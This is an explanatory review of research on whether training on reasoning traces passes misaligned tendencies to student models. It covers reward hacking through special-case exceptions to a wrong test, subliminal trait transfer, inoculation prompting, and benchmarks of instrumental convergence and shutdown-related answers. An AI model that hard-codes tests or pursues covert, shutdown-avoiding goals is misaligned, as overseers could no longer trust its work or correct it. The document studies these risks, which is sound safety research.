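Filtering the traces for correct and honest answers may not be enough. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) used programming problems with test cases, one of them deliberately wrong. A correct program fails that test, so a model can pass it only by writing an exception for that input, which counted as a hack.

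The experiment had three steps:

1. The team told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special exceptions. With this instruction it hacked in 28% of its responses.
2. They sampled up to ten responses to each problem and discarded every hack, using a language model as judge and then checking by hand. This left 146 responses with honest solutions.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these responses, but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

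After fine-tuning, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the training examples still included the instruction, the model hacked less often than before fine-tuning, as one would expect after training on honest solutions.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the solutions. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, and one test wrongly gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model writes that it could add a workaround for this test but will start with the correct logic, and then submits a program without the workaround.

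In that trace, the teacher considers a bad step and then rejects it. SFT makes both parts more likely, as it does with the mistake and the return in the Countdown trace. A student can therefore learn to consider the workaround, and it may not reject it on a new problem. Imitating backtracking carries this risk in particular because a trace with reversals includes the options that the teacher rejected.

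The effect also depended on the student model. When the team trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 responses, GPT-4o hacked more often afterwards, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. A model that already considers workarounds has little more to learn about them from the traces, so the honest endings probably had more influence. For every model, removing the instruction still led to more hacking than keeping it.

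The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning text from that of the programs that follow. Training on the programs alone would do that, as several commenters on the post suggested. One of them added that SFT clearly makes a given line of reasoning more common, but may do so through a different computation from the one that first produced it. The student would then discuss the tests as the teacher does, without sharing whatever made the teacher aim to pass them. Another commenter suspected that learning to backtrack might itself encourage hacking, since a model that keeps trying new approaches may eventually try a dishonest one. Nobody has tested this in that setting.

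The team also considered a stranger explanation, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning: a student model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program removes any response that contains anything except numbers. A second copy of the original model is fine-tuned on the remaining 10,000 lists. It then names cats as its favorite animal more often than before.

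If this effect normally requires the teacher and student to share a base model, a student with a different base model should not pick up the trait. *Training a Reward Hacker* used this as a test and found that the traces increased hacking in every student compared with ordinary training on the same responses. It concluded that readable content in the reasoning must account for at least part of the increase. A hidden signal could still have added to the increase in GPT-4o-mini, where it was largest.

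Nief and colleagues found that the hidden signal is fragile in the openly available models they tested. It appeared when they used LoRA to train a small set of added parameters, and was strongest when that set was of intermediate size. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, a standard instruction placed before the conversation. One Qwen model trained on a wolf-lover's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

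A preference that fades when someone removes one line from the prompt is unlikely to be a standing aim. The same-base condition also makes this route unlikely for s1.1 or DeepSeek's distilled models, whose teacher and students had different base models. It could matter when developers train a model by reinforcement learning and then train a fresh copy of the same base on its traces, as Cai and colleagues did with puzzles. It also can't be ruled out for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

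Reasoning traces can also weaken an unwanted tendency. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad behavior together with a prompt that asks for it, so that the model will connect the behavior with that prompt and behave well otherwise. However, the same prompt can bring the behavior back. The team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on responses from Qwen3-32B. The prompt brought the behavior back in 18.4% of cases when Qwen3-32B had responded without reasoning, and in 3.1% when the training text included its full reasoning traces. The rate was 6.3% when Qwen3-32B had reasoned but the team deleted its reasoning from the training text, so most of the improvement did not come from copying the traces.

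This result is compatible with the reward-hacking experiment. In both, the student seems to learn when a behavior is appropriate from whatever reason for it appears in the training text. Removing the instruction to pass the tests removed the reason for the test-focused reasoning, and the student then produced such reasoning without being asked. Full traces may do the opposite by supplying extra context that ties the bad behavior to its original setting, which is how *Conditional misalignment* explains its finding.

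Distillation's other side effects are also mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, stereotyped answers rose from 4.91% to 10.50%, but in one test, leaks of private information fell from 96.53% to 49.70%. The paper warns that distillation can pass on a teacher's biases. But these are tendencies in what a model writes, and a bias can persist across many tasks without the model aiming for any outcome.

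### Looking for a standing aim

Many writers on AI risk expect capable agents to share certain intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. This is called instrumental convergence. He et al. (2025) built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks, to test whether RL-trained language models are more likely to pursue such goals. In one task, the model is organizing a climate conference that some influential skeptics plan to attend, and it has to say whether it would consider subtle steps that humans might not notice.

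Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran this benchmark on OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 stages of its training in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the tested behavior. OLMo-3 also undergoes direct preference optimization (DPO) between SFT and reinforcement learning, which trains the model on preferred and rejected responses.

| Stage | Responses judged instrumental |
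|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final RL-trained model | 11.8% |

The rate thus fell from 38.2% at the start of reinforcement learning to 11.8% at the end. Between the SFT model and the final model, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 changed the other way. Chance would produce such a split only about 2% of the time. In a larger OLMo-3 model, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end. If outcome RL steadily built up a standing aim of this kind, the rates should have risen.

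The measurements are less reliable than the table suggests. At step 200, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55.3% of responses. Two judges who decided independently could have agreed on up to 54%, so Gemini's judgments give little support to the peak. Agreement was higher for the SFT model (75.0%) and the final model (88.2%), but these are exactly the shares of responses that GPT-4o had judged harmless. Gemini may have given every response at those two stages a score of zero, which would also fit the average differences between the judges' scores. In that case, its scores show no decline between the two stages.

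Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If traces grew during training, the limit may have cut off more of the later responses before the model proposed any action.

The main limitation is that the benchmark measures only text. The prompt provides the goal, often hints at the questionable method and gives the model nothing to act on. Alparslan and colleagues say that a positive score doesn't establish an internal goal, and that a lower score could mean the model has the same tendencies but expresses such reasoning less often. The result therefore concerns how the model writes about goals, and it is unknown whether it applies to anything beyond the text.

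*The Hot Mess of AI* measures how consistent a model's failures are. A model with a stable but wrong aim should miss in the same direction each time. Suppose one model always lands 2 above a target, while another lands 2 above it half the time and 2 below it the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance the error-incoherence, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

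They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Even among responses to the same question, the longer half was more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions needing longer reasoning. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest questions.

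Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every case except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues believe that better backtracking and error correction explain this, though they did not test it. They reason that small random errors build up over a long trace unless something corrects them. Backtracking in response to errors would correct them and bring different attempts back to the same answer, while needless backtracking would add chances to go wrong. Measuring incoherence before and after removing the backtracking from a model's traces could show which kind the model does.

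Most of these tasks reveal little about whether a model has a stable goal, because a model that wanted to avoid shutdown would have no reason to keep choosing the same wrong answer in chemistry. The safety questions are more relevant. When the team asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample. A stable goal of staying switched on should have produced more consistent answers, unless the model concealed it. But these models had all had extensive training of several kinds, and the study did not compare copying traces with reinforcement learning, so it can't show which is more likely to produce a stable goal.
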